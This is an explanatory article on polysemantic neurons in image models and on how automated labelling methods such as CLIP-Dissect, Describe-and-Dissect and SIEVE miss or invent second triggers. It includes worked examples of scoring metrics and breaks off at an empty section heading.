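# Polysemantic neurons in vision models and whether automated labelling can find more than one concept per neuron

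## Neurons with several triggers, and how labels are assigned

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network that responds strongly to two or more things people regard as unrelated, such as apples and sports fields. These neurons are a problem for researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, who want to give each neuron a short description, or label, and use the labels to reason about the network. Since a single model can have several hundred thousand neurons, researchers label them with software, most of which returns one label per neuron. When a neuron has several triggers (visual patterns that reliably make it respond strongly), one label can be accurate but omit the other triggers. Several lines of research have tried to recover the omitted triggers.

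### From an image to one number

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each of which slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer before it. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, and the filter and its map together make up a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesising images that activate parts of a network, uses "neuron" to mean a single position in the grid, as distinct from the whole channel. Labelling work generally treats the whole channel as the neuron, since the same filter operates at every position.

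To rank images by how strongly they excite a neuron, a researcher needs one number per image instead of a grid. A common way to get it is global average pooling, which takes the mean of the map:

a = (1 / HW) · Σ A(x, y)

Here A is an activation map with H rows and W columns, and a is the neuron's activation for that image. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) average the maps from a 2,048-channel layer of the image classifier Inception V3, so that each image becomes a list of 2,048 activations. Averaging loses information. On an 8 by 8 map, a response of 32 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same average, 0.5, as a response of 0.5 everywhere. Taking the maximum would separate these cases, but it would ignore how much of the image the pattern fills. Under averaging, a trigger that usually occupies a small corner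 of an image ranks lower than one that fills the frame.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the token's vector and σ is a nonlinear function. A neuron is usually one entry of σ(W₁h + b₁). Because σ acts on each entry separately, neurons are more natural units to examine than arbitrary directions in the token vector. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) count 352,256 such neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes in both images and text, across 32 blocks of 11,008 neurons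 each. Each neuron has one activation per image token. Arranged by patch position, these activations form a map much like a convolutional one, and researchers can pool it in the same way.

The probing dataset is the set of images that a researcher runs through the network to record these activations. People or programs decide what a neuron responds to by inspecting its top-activating images, the ones that activate it most strongly. The share of the dataset they inspect varies widely. O'Mahony and colleagues keep 100 of roughly 130,000 images (less than 0.1 percent), Xu and colleagues keep 50 of about 23,000 (0.2 percent), and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, keep 1,000 of 50,000 (2 percent). A trigger that produces high but not extreme activations may not appear in the smallest of these selections. A trigger that is missing from the probing dataset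 cannot be found at all, and O'Mahony and colleagues name this dependence on the data as a limitation of their work.

### Unrelated triggers and their look-alikes

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, report that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They use feature visualization to argue that the neuron isn't detecting a subtle property these share, such as a rounded shape with two bright spots, which would fit both eyes and headlights. The technique starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise it, so everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation.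 The images for this neuron contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle shared feature.

*Feature Visualization* had described the same neuron a little over two years earlier, listing slightly different triggers: cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The 2020 description dropped foxes and added cat legs. If specialists who study one neuron closely list different triggers, there is no obvious correct list against which to score an automated method. The earlier article also shows how easily a search can miss a trigger. Ordinary optimisation produces one image that strongly excites the neuron. To find cats, foxes and cars, the authors optimised several images at once and penalised similarity between them.

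Other neurons can look just as mixed in a row of top-activating images without being polysemantic. Some are multifaceted, meaning they respond to one thing in several appearances. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the output neuron for the ImageNet class "grocery store", which responds to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. These pictures look very different, but they all show grocery stores, and the network was trained to activate the neuron for all of them. Multifaceted neurons also occur in the middle of a network. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds one for dog heads. Separate neurons detect heads that face left and heads that face right, the two pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to both. A polysemantic neuron could have much the same wiring, but this one is multifaceted because both detectors are for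 dog heads.

Some neurons respond to a broad concept with many members. One neuron in *Feature Visualization* responds to many kinds of ball. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes neurons with logical formulas over a list of words. It classes a unit whose formula joins indoor greenhouses, greenhouses and vegetable gardens under plants, but marks another unit, "mountains/highway", as polysemantic. The shared property can also be a shape. Neuron 16 in the study by O'Mahony and colleagues responds to elliptical shapes in images from many categories, and they count it as monosemantic, meaning that all its triggers fall under one concept. Someone who listed only the names of the objects in its top-activating images would probably have called it polysemantic.

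The distinction matters for labelling because "grocery store" and "plants" are usable labels, whereas any single word that covered both cat faces and car fronts would also cover many things that don't activate the neuron.

Authors use the terms "polysemantic" and "multifaceted" inconsistently. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemanticity in machine learning to Nguyen and colleagues, whose supplementary material classes a neuron with unrelated triggers as multifaceted. It adds that neuroscientists usually use the term "mixed selectivity". The glossary in *Zoom In* treats polysemantic neurons as a special case of multifaceted ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, treats the two as distinct. A faceted neuron might respond to knives, forks and spoons, and a polysemantic one to dice and poetry. This distinction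 depends on whether the triggers share a meaning, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of shared meaning is still subjective.

### One concept or two

Xu and colleagues describe a neuron in LLaVA that responds to airplanes and airports, in both pictures and text. They present it as monosemantic but note that "airplane" and "airport" could count as two concepts or as one, "aviation". In the same appendix, they class a neuron that responds to donuts and carrots as polysemantic, although "food" would cover both.

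A broader label can at least be tested. If "food" is the right description, bread and soup should activate the neuron too. If only donuts and carrots do, two narrow labels describe it better. "Aviation" can be tested the same way, with cockpits and control towers. The test still requires judgment, because someone has to decide how many members of the category must activate the neuron, and how strongly.

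O'Mahony and colleagues make that choice with an adjustable distance threshold. They group a neuron's top-activating images by how similar the network's activations for them are, and merge any groups closer together than the threshold. At the threshold they used, neuron 1 of the late layer they analysed has two groups, one of general underwater scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. At a larger threshold the groups merge and the neuron has one concept. They also report that most of the neurons they analysed in this layer showed some polysemanticity, and *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) says that many neurons in intermediate layers can be considered polysemantic. Both claims are plausible, but any count of polysemantic neurons would depend on how finely concepts are divided.

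Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and interventions on its activation change the model's behaviour in ways associated with both. Top-activating images can provide evidence for the first condition but not the second, which has to be tested by changing the neuron's activation and observing the model's output.

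### Why neurons acquire several triggers

The main proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it with a simple model. A layer's activations form a vector h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image and wᵢ is the direction that encodes it. A layer with m neurons has m dimensions, so at most m directions can be perpendicular to one another. If d is larger than m, some directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature then picks up a little of the others. This interference does limited harm if the features are sparse, meaning that few appear in any one image. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an instance in InceptionV1. Its layer mixed4c has a neuron for cars, which responds to wheels at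 the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer saves a neuron by spreading the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two do not appear together.

A neuron can also have several triggers when the network has enough neurons for all its features. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation is enough to cause this. If two features have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, one neuron rises with either feature, although the features do not overlap. Barez and colleagues, who treat superposition as a hypothesis that still lacks proof, cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arise even with at least as many neurons as features. A neuron with several triggers is therefore not by itself evidence of superposition, and a wider network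 would not necessarily be free of such neurons. For this reason, some researchers have moved from studying single neurons to studying directions across many neurons, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which learn such directions from a network's activations.

### How software assigns a label

Automated labelling commonly takes three steps. A program first records the neuron's activations over the probing dataset. It then proposes a label from the top-activating images, either by choosing from a fixed list of words (the concept vocabulary) or by having a language model that accepts images write a free-form description. Finally, it scores the label by how well the label predicts which images, or which parts of them, activate the neuron. Scoring formulas vary by method.

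The label can change a great deal depending on what the program shows the language model. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, five pictures of indoor scenes that strongly activated one neuron. GPT-4o wrote that the neuron responds to things related to indoor settings or rooms. When they highlighted the most active regions of the same pictures, GPT-4o instead wrote that it responds to things related to lamps.

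The limit of one label per neuron often comes from this second step, before any scoring. Xu and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o begin with the premise that "each neuron looks for some particular thing" and ask for a one-sentence summary. Following them could lead the model to choose a phrase broad enough to cover everything in the pictures, or to describe the majority and leave out the rest.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* also assigns one label per neuron in its main procedure, but it tests a variant that keeps several of the best candidates. To avoid near-duplicates, the variant compares candidates using CLIP, a model that represents text and images as vectors in a common space, and keeps only the top-ranked labels where the similarity exceeds 0.81. For one neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50, the variant identified polka dots, metal textures,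 and the mostly black-and-white colouring of these textures. The first two may well be separate triggers, but the third describes the colour of the other two, so a method can return three labels for a neuron after finding at most two triggers.

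## Why one label misdescribes such a neuron

When a neuron responds to both boats and lamps, a labelling program can fail to identify the lamps. Some published methods score "lamp" as a candidate but discard it because "boat" scored higher. Others blend the lamp and boat images into one vaguer description, or leave the lamp images out of the analysis. The usual scores for checking labels often don't reveal this problem, because a label can score well without covering everything that activates the neuron.

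### Where the second trigger drops out

In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), Oikarinen and Weng present a method that picks each neuron's label from the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP rates how well every word fits every probing image, and the method converts these ratings into p(t|x), the probability that word t describes image x. A second probability, p(x ∈ B), expresses how likely image x is to belong to B, the set of images that show what the neuron responds to. Each word then gets a score:

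score(t) = Σ log(1 + p(x ∈ B) · (p(t|x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

The sum runs over the probing images. The last term lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many neurons in the same layer. Oikarinen and Weng set p(x ∈ B) to 0.998 for the neuron's top image, decrease it linearly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to zero for all the others, so only the top 100 images contribute to the sum.

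Suppose the top 50 images show boats, the next 50 show lamps, and CLIP is always certain and correct, so that p(t|x) is either 1 or 0. "Boat" loses between 3.5 and 4.1 points on each lamp image, about 190 in all. "Lamp" loses between 4.1 and 6.2 points on each boat image, about 240 in all, because the boat images rank higher and so carry more weight. If the two words are equally common in the rest of the layer, "boat" scores higher, and CLIP-Dissect outputs only the highest-scoring word. Printing more of the ranking might reveal "lamp", but the words just below "boat" are likely to be "ship", "vessel" and other near-synonyms that fit the same images.

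One label is enough for neurons in a classifier's final layer, since each stands for one class. When Oikarinen and Weng used the ImageNet class names as the vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect gave 95 percent of ResNet-50's final-layer neurons the correct name. We can infer little from that result about neurons in earlier layers, which nobody trained to stand for one thing. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that some neurons may perform different functions at different activation ranges, and that current methods mostly can't capture this.

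The method suits large surveys because it is fast, labelling five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied it to four vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. They kept the neurons whose labels fitted better than the layer's average, a little over 300 per layer, and sorted the labels into categories. Early layers responded mostly to colours and textures, and later ones to objects and organisms. The researchers acknowledge that their approach requires neurons to be at least somewhat monosemantic, and many are not. They would count a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts as an organism neuron or a machine neuron, or exclude it if neither label fitted well. The trend from colours to objects would probably still appear if every concept were counted, but their number of different concepts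 in each layer is likely to be too low.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* introduces Describe-and-Dissect, a method that writes its own labels instead of choosing them from a list. It first adds crops of the most active image regions to the probing dataset. The captioning model BLIP then captions each top-activating image, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo turns the captions into five candidate labels. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each candidate. The method scores each candidate on how strongly its images activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original top images, and keeps the one with the best combined score.

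Here the second trigger is most likely to be lost when GPT-3.5 condenses the captions, because it is instructed to find similarities between most of them. Like the instructions that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, these instructions favour either the majority's trigger or a vague phrase. The paper's failure cases include both errors: a neuron that it describes as uninterpretable or polysemantic was labelled "patterned items", and another neuron's label described only one element of the images. The final selection makes the loss more likely, since images of a less common trigger resemble fewer of the top images.

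Summarising the captions helped avoid labels that were too specific. When the researchers used single captions as candidates instead, a neuron that responds to the colour orange received a label about a pile of oranges, which fitted only one of its images. The paper points out that a summary can also name two things by joining them with "and", but the procedure does not require this.

Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, remove other triggers on purpose. They take a neuron's 50 top-activating images and keep the 36 that are most alike, by choosing the set S that makes the largest distance between any two of its members as small as possible:

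S* = argmin over |S| = 36 of max ‖h(u) − h(v)‖, for u, v in S

Here h(u) is CLIP's vector for image u. They shrink the 36 images, tile them into a single picture, and ask GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, what concept the images share. They use the filter because neurons can be polysemantic, and in trials GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when the images shared no single concept.

This filter can discard up to 14 of the 50 images. If 38 show boats and 12 show lamps, the most similar 36 are probably all boats, and GPT-4V will return a confident, accurate label for the boats that doesn't mention the lamps. If the images are evenly split, at least 11 of each kind remain, and GPT-4V receives the mixture the filter is meant to prevent. The loss of the discarded images is harder to undo than CLIP-Dissect's loss, because no later step receives them.

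### A variant that returns several labels

The variant of Describe-and-Dissect that keeps several candidates changes only the final selection. The candidates still come from a summary of what most captions share, so they can't include a trigger that the summary omitted.

Its CLIP cut-off for near-duplicates also compares the wording of the labels without checking whether they apply to different images, so the polka-dot neuron could receive a separate label for its colouring. A better check would be to keep a second label only if it fits strongly activating images that the first doesn't fit.

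*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* illustrates the multi-label variant with example neurons but gives no scores for it. The examples show that the variant can produce several distinct phrases, but not how often the extra labels name a real second trigger. The paper's main human study tested the single-label version. Raters compared labels from four methods and chose this version's label as the best in 51 percent of cases for ResNet-50 and 55 percent for a smaller network trained on scenes. They judged the labels against each neuron's ten top-activating images, so they couldn't have noticed a trigger missing from those ten.

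### How researchers score a label

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a benchmark that can score any text label for a neuron. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the label. The researchers then run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and compare the neuron's activations for the two sets. The control set normally contains a balanced selection of images from all the classes the network learned, including any class the label names.

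They make the comparison in two ways. The first is AUC, the probability that an image of the labelled concept activates the neuron more than a random control image:

AUC = (1 / nm) · Σ Σ 1[a < b]

The sums run over the n control activations a and the m activations b for the generated images, and 1[a < b] equals 1 when a is smaller than b and 0 otherwise. A perfect label scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.5. The second is the mean activation difference (MAD), which measures how far the average generated image lies above the average control image, in standard deviations of the control activations:

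MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / standard deviation of a

Kopf and colleagues checked both AUC and MAD, which has no upper limit, on output neurons, whose correct label is the name of their class. Across four networks, correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. AUC can therefore be used to distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. The check doesn't address whether a correct label is complete, because each output neuron has only one intended concept.

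Hoang and colleagues use nearly the same formula as AUC but replace the control photographs with generated images of sibling concepts. For the label "nfl team merchandise", which scored 0.984, one sibling was tennis team merchandise. Using siblings tests a label's exact wording more strictly, because "golden retriever" would score poorly against other breeds if the neuron responded to all dogs. But it is less likely to reveal that a label is incomplete. If a neuron labelled "boat" also responded to lamps, the comparison images would show siblings such as cars and trains and hardly ever lamps, since a secondary trigger is unrelated to the dominant concept.

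Simulation correlation compares a label's predictions with the neuron's activations over a whole dataset. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the neuron's real activation for image i, sᵢ is the activation predicted from the label alone, and ā and s̄ are their averages. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that searches for labels in a loop. Its prediction is the similarity between the label and each image, computed with SigLIP, a model of the same kind as CLIP. Images of a second trigger count against an incomplete label here, because the neuron responds to them but the predicted activation is low.

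### A neuron for boats and lamps

An invented dataset of 1,000 images shows how far these measures can disagree. The 50 images of boats each give an activation of 4, the 50 of lamps give 3, and the other 900 give 0. All 1,000 serve as the control set, and images generated from a label activate the neuron exactly as real ones do. For the correlation, each label predicts 1 for images that fit it and 0 for the rest. The last column gives coverage, which is the share of the neuron's strong activations that the label accounts for. Every boat and lamp image counts as a strong activation.

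| Label | AUC | MAD | Simulation correlation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 0.95 | 3.44 | 0.79 | 50% |
| lamp | 0.90 | 2.49 | 0.57 | 50% |
| boat or lamp | 0.93 | 2.97 | 0.99 | 100% |
| object (fits every image) | 0.09 | 0 | undefined | 100% |

A boat image activates the neuron more strongly than the 50 lamps and the 900 other images in the control set, and ties with the 50 boats. Since ties don't count, "boat" has an AUC of 950/1,000, or 0.95. No label could score higher on this control set, and without the boats in it the score would be 1. "Boat" would also have an AUC of 0.95 for a neuron that didn't respond to lamps, so leaving out lamps doesn't lower the label's score. A label can therefore have a near-perfect AUC and miss half of the neuron's strong responses.

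"Boat or lamp" describes the neuron completely, but it has a lower AUC and a lower MAD than "boat". Half of the images it covers are lamps, which activate the neuron less and lower the average. A program that searches for the label with the highest AUC or MAD would therefore choose "boat" even if its output format allowed a list. Only the correlation is higher for the full description, at 0.99 compared with 0.79 for "boat".

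A broader label doesn't solve the problem. If every image contains some object, "object" covers both triggers but makes the same prediction for all 1,000 images. Its MAD is zero, and its correlation is undefined because the predictions don't vary. Its AUC of 0.09 is below chance only because of the many ties, and counting each tie as half a win would make it exactly 0.5. A less extreme label, such as "man-made object", does little better. If it fitted 500 of the images, including all the boats and lamps, its correlation would be 0.33, well below that of "boat", even though "boat" covers only half as many of the strong responses.

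Real labels of this kind also score badly. Kopf and colleagues found that MILAN, a captioning method trained on human descriptions of neurons, tends to produce phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns". Its average AUC was at most 0.65 on each of the six networks they tested. They add that such phrases are hard to turn into images, which probably lowers the scores further.

Correlation can also favour an incomplete label when the second trigger is much weaker than the first. If lamps gave an activation of 1 instead of 3, "boat" would have a correlation of 0.97 and "boat or lamp" only 0.85, because the complete label predicts the same response to boats and lamps. In this dataset, "boat" scores higher when the lamp activation is below about 1.7. Predicting a smaller value for lamps than for boats would avoid the problem, but a plain list of words doesn't specify how strong each response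 should be.

AUC and correlation also diverge on real neurons. Zaigrajew and colleagues scored four methods on six combinations of network and training data, using 100 neurons for each combination. Their method, LINE, averaged an AUC of 0.95 but a correlation of only 0.047. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.84 and 0.024. Describe-and-Dissect had the lowest AUC, 0.76, but the second-highest correlation, 0.041, even though a bug in its original code affected its results on two of the networks.

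Missing triggers are probably not the only reason for such low correlations. SigLIP's similarity scores predict a neuron's activation only crudely, and much of the variation across a dataset may come from small responses that no short label describes. Still, the low correlations show that labels with a high AUC can predict very little of what a neuron does over a full set of images. Zaigrajew and colleagues report the correlation partly because neither AUC nor MAD passes every sanity check in a set published in 2025.

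### Triggers below the top of the ranking

In the invented dataset, a program that examined the top 50 images would find 50 boats. Real activations vary from image to image, but even then very few lamps often rank among the top images. If 100,000 images included 5,000 boats and 5,000 lamps, and their activations were normally distributed with means of 4 for boats and 3 for lamps and a standard deviation of 0.5, the top 100 images would usually contain no lamps, although the average lamp activates the neuron three-quarters as much as the average boat. With a standard deviation of 1, about five of the top 100 would be lamps. Rarity has a similar effect. If lamps activated the neuron as much as boats but were 50 times less common, only about two of the top 100 images would show one.

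Labelling methods work with selections of this size or smaller. CLIP-Dissect uses 100 images per neuron, Hoang and colleagues start from 50 in most of their experiments, and MILAN uses 15. The probing dataset that Dorszewski and colleagues used with CLIP-Dissect has 113,305 images, so the label depends on less than 0.1 percent of them. Kopf and colleagues object to human evaluations for the same reason. Annotators usually describe the images that activate a neuron most, so a label that matches their descriptions fits those images but may not represent the neuron's overall behaviour. The Describe-and-Dissect researchers consider the focus on top activations a problem of all existing methods and know of no good solution. Activations alone can't show whether the weaker responses affect the network's output.

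Examining more images raises the share of lamps only slowly. In the bell-curve example with the smaller spread, the selection would need about 4,000 images before lamps made up a tenth of it. A language model given all 4,000 captions and asked what most of them shared would still answer "boats".

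## Grouping a neuron's images before naming them

A program can sort a neuron's top-activating images into groups and name each group separately, rather than naming only what most of the images share. Clustering methods collect images that strongly activate the neuron, convert each image into a vector (an embedding) so that similar images lie close together, group nearby vectors into clusters, and label each cluster. A neuron that responds to boats and lamps can then receive a label for each, provided that the collection includes enough lamps and the clustering separates them from the boats.

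The grouping depends on where the vectors come from. O'Mahony and colleagues use activations from the neuron's own layer, while other methods use a separate model, such as CLIP. For example, the images for the elliptical-shape neuron form a single cluster in the network's own activations, but CLIP might well separate them by the objects they show. PURE and DUNE instead split a neuron by the earlier units that drive it.

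### From separate pictures to concept vectors

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues grouped images to produce better pictures, not labels. They synthesised a separate picture for each type of image that activates a neuron, and found that this gave more appropriate colours and a more coherent overall structure. The eight pictures they show for the "grocery store" neuron all belong to one concept, so the number of groups is not a count of unrelated triggers.

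O'Mahony and colleagues cluster a polysemantic neuron's top 100 images. They measure the distance between every pair of the images' activation vectors, then use agglomerative clustering. This method starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. It stops when the next merge would exceed a distance threshold.

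A second algorithm, k-means, then regroups the images into as many clusters as were left at that point. The researchers remove images that fit their cluster poorly and any cluster with fewer than five images. They average the vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length one. This gives a concept vector, a direction across all 2,048 neurons in the layer.

For neuron 35, the procedure found three clusters: apples, sports scenes, and three images dominated by a net-like pattern. It dropped the net images, a possible third trigger, because they fell below the five-image minimum. This left two unrelated triggers, apples and sports, and only 52 of the 100 images. The other 48 may be atypical apples and sports scenes, or they may include further triggers. Other neurons in the layer had equally unrelated pairs, such as peacocks and vans, or toilet paper rolls and the faces of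 one breed of dog.

Eight people, three of them experts in the field, evaluated concepts from the first eight neurons. They picked out the image that didn't belong with the others every time, and agreed with suggested labels 97 percent of the time. However, they saw the images furthest along each concept vector, which may not strongly activate the original neuron. For example, a direction across 2,048 neurons could pick out apples that barely activate neuron 35. The study supports the claim that the vectors represent coherent concepts, but it doesn't measure how much of the neuron's behaviour those concepts cover.

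### Clustering followed by a check

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, which automates the naming and tests each name on new images. SIEVE works on the layer just before a classifier's output and first excludes neurons without a clear preference. It divides the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations by their median and keeps the neuron if the ratio is above 10, which means that the top 1 percent of images activate it more than ten times as strongly as a typical image does. It then takes the 20 images that activate each remaining neuron most strongly.

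It then crops each image to the region that most activates the neuron, so that the background has less influence on the grouping. Agglomerative clustering sorts the crops, with the number of clusters chosen to make them compact and well separated. For each cluster C, SIEVE compares the crops with every concept t in a fixed vocabulary:

g(t, C) = (1 / |C|) · Σ s(x, t)

Here s(x, t) is CLIP's similarity between crop x and concept t, and the sum runs over the crops in the cluster. SIEVE keeps the two concepts with the highest averages, so a neuron with two clusters can receive four candidate labels, some of which may be near-synonyms.

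To check a candidate, Stable Diffusion generates n images from it. The activation rate is the share of them that activate the neuron above a threshold T, which only 1 percent of the probing images exceed:

AR = (1 / n) · Σ 1[a(x) > T]

SIEVE calculates the mean activation rate across the candidates, discards those below it, and recalculates the mean for those that remain.

On ResNet-50, with a vocabulary of 3,000 common words, SIEVE achieved a mean activation rate of 86.29 percent, compared with 57.91 percent for CLIP-Dissect and 51.46 percent for Describe-and-Dissect. Ji and colleagues say their labels activate the neurons about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method.

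This comparison probably overstates the difference in label quality, because discarding below-average labels raises the average. Suppose half of CLIP-Dissect's labels had an activation rate of 90 percent and the other half 26 percent. Their mean would be 58 percent, close to the real figure, but SIEVE's filter would raise it to 90 percent. The paper doesn't mention applying the filter to the other methods' labels.

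Ji and colleagues also ran SIEVE without the final check, and its rate fell to 72.87 percent. Nearly half of its 28-point lead over CLIP-Dissect therefore comes from discarding candidates. Some of the rest may come from excluding neurons without a clear preference, which are probably harder to label. With the check but without this exclusion, the rate was 77.90 percent. A fairer test would score every method on the same neurons with the same filter, or report how many neurons and labels each method leaves out. The paper does not report these counts. Filtering is still useful for someone who would rather have no label than a wrong one.

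The activation rate also can't show whether clustering recovered more triggers. Removing the clustering step lowered it only from 86.29 to 81.52 percent, but the measure has no penalty for missing a trigger. If "boat" had a rate of 95 percent and "lamp" 60 percent, reporting both would give a mean of 77.5 percent, and reporting only "boat" would give 95. SIEVE's filter would remove "lamp", even if it correctly named a weaker trigger, if the mean before filtering is the 72.87 percent measured without the check.

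The fixed 1 percent threshold causes a related problem when triggers are common. In the earlier example of 5,000 boats and 5,000 lamps among 100,000 images, the threshold would be about 4.4 with the smaller spread of activations. Only about 20 percent of the boats and 0.2 percent of the lamps would exceed it, so both labels would have low rates despite being correct. If the dataset contained only 400 of each, and other images hardly activated the neuron, all the boats and lamps would be in the top 1 percent and both labels would pass.

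A weaker trigger may not reach the check. In the tests on ImageNet networks, SIEVE chooses its 20 images from 50,000, and clustering can't find a trigger that appears in none of those 20.

### Extra labels without extra triggers

Neuron 162 in ResNet-18 illustrates the opposite error, finding too many concepts. Its top-activating images led to two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for "small round beards", so Ji and colleagues conclude that the beard label may be incorrect. Without this check, a reader could have taken the two labels as evidence that the neuron was polysemantic.

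SIEVE keeps two concepts per cluster, so both labels may have come from a single group of images, perhaps of curly-coated dogs with beard-like muzzles. Even two clusters wouldn't establish that the neuron has two triggers, because clustering separates images that look different whether or not the neuron responds to the difference. Photographs of dogs on grass and dogs on sofas could form two clusters for a neuron that responds only to the dogs' coats. Cropping makes this less likely, but crops can still differ in lighting, angle or colour.

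A rate of 0.26 isn't negligible, since only 0.01 of the probing images exceed the threshold. Generated pictures of beards probably include some curly hair, which would explain the result without a second trigger. But a second, weaker trigger could produce the same rate. A researcher could test between these explanations by generating images of bearded animals with smooth coats and checking whether the neuron still responds.

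The check also depends on the image generator. Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, and the generated images differed visibly from the real ones in perspective and texture. SIEVE's activation rate was 75.45 percent, compared with 84.40 percent for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes. A low rate can therefore result from poor images of a correct concept.

Some of SIEVE's labels add detail without identifying a new concept. For one neuron in a vision transformer, it gives "short dense coat" where the other methods may give only "dog". For another, it gives two descriptions, including "bristles of various colors", where the other methods give a single object such as "brush". These labels may be more accurate, but they are weak evidence that a neuron responds to unrelated things.

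### Choosing the number of clusters

SIEVE chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its cluster, and b its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The image's score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The program averages the score s over the images for each possible number of clusters and chooses the number with the highest average. The score is 0.6 if the images are typically 0.4 apart within clusters and 1.0 apart between them, and it drops to 0.2 if the distance between clusters is only 0.5.

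The score is undefined for a single cluster because there is no other cluster to measure b against. A program that relies on the score alone must therefore choose at least two clusters, even for a monosemantic neuron. Ji and colleagues give no separate rule for keeping all the images together. The program could require a minimum score before accepting a split, but someone would have to set that minimum.

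The distance threshold that O'Mahony and colleagues use does allow a single cluster, as they found for a neuron that responds to dark backgrounds. But it has to be tuned for each layer, and small adjustments can change the number of clusters. The neuron for coral scenes and scuba divers has two clusters at thresholds from about 14 to 17 and one above that. Neuron 35, which responds to apples and sports scenes, keeps two clusters over a much wider range, from about 16 to 28, which matches the intuition that its concepts are less related. The distance at which the last two clusters merge is therefore more informative than the number of clusters at any one threshold.

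Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid choosing a number by always using two clusters. SemanticLens is a set of tools for searching and comparing a network's neurons through embeddings of their top-activating images. To measure polysemanticity, it crops these images to the relevant regions, embeds the crops with a vision model such as DINOv2, and divides them into two clusters. It then adds up the vectors in each cluster. If the sums are u₁ and u₂, the general formula reduces to:

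polysemanticity = 1 − cos(u₁, u₂)

The value is 0 when the two sums point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. SemanticLens splits the images of a monosemantic neuron too, but the two clusters will be similar, so the value will be low. The measure can't count triggers, because a neuron with three triggers will still have only two clusters. It could also miss a trigger that appears in one or two images, if the clustering algorithm divides the dominant concept's images instead.

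Dreyer and colleagues compared the measure with human judgments collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Participants looked at a neuron's 20 top-activating crops and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The researchers scored one theme as 0, two or more as 1, and no theme as 0.5. Control questions showed crops from either one neuron with a clear theme or two such neurons mixed together. The researchers removed results with less than 72 percent accuracy on these controls, which left 85 of 108.

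They report correlations above 0.74 between people's judgments and their computed measures of polysemanticity, the clarity of a neuron's theme, and the similarity of two neurons. Their polysemanticity measure performed better than one based on how much clearer the images became after clustering. These results suggest that software can detect a visible mixture much as people do, but they don't rule out triggers that were missing from the 20 crops.

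The measure also doesn't give the neuron a second label. To label a neuron, SemanticLens averages the embeddings of all its images and searches a list for the concept closest to the average. The average for a boat-and-lamp neuron would lie between the two, so the neuron could receive the label "boat", a vague label or no label, even if its polysemanticity value was high. Labelling u₁ and u₂ separately would be a small change to the method, but it would produce two labels for every neuron, including monosemantic ones.

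### Naming each image first

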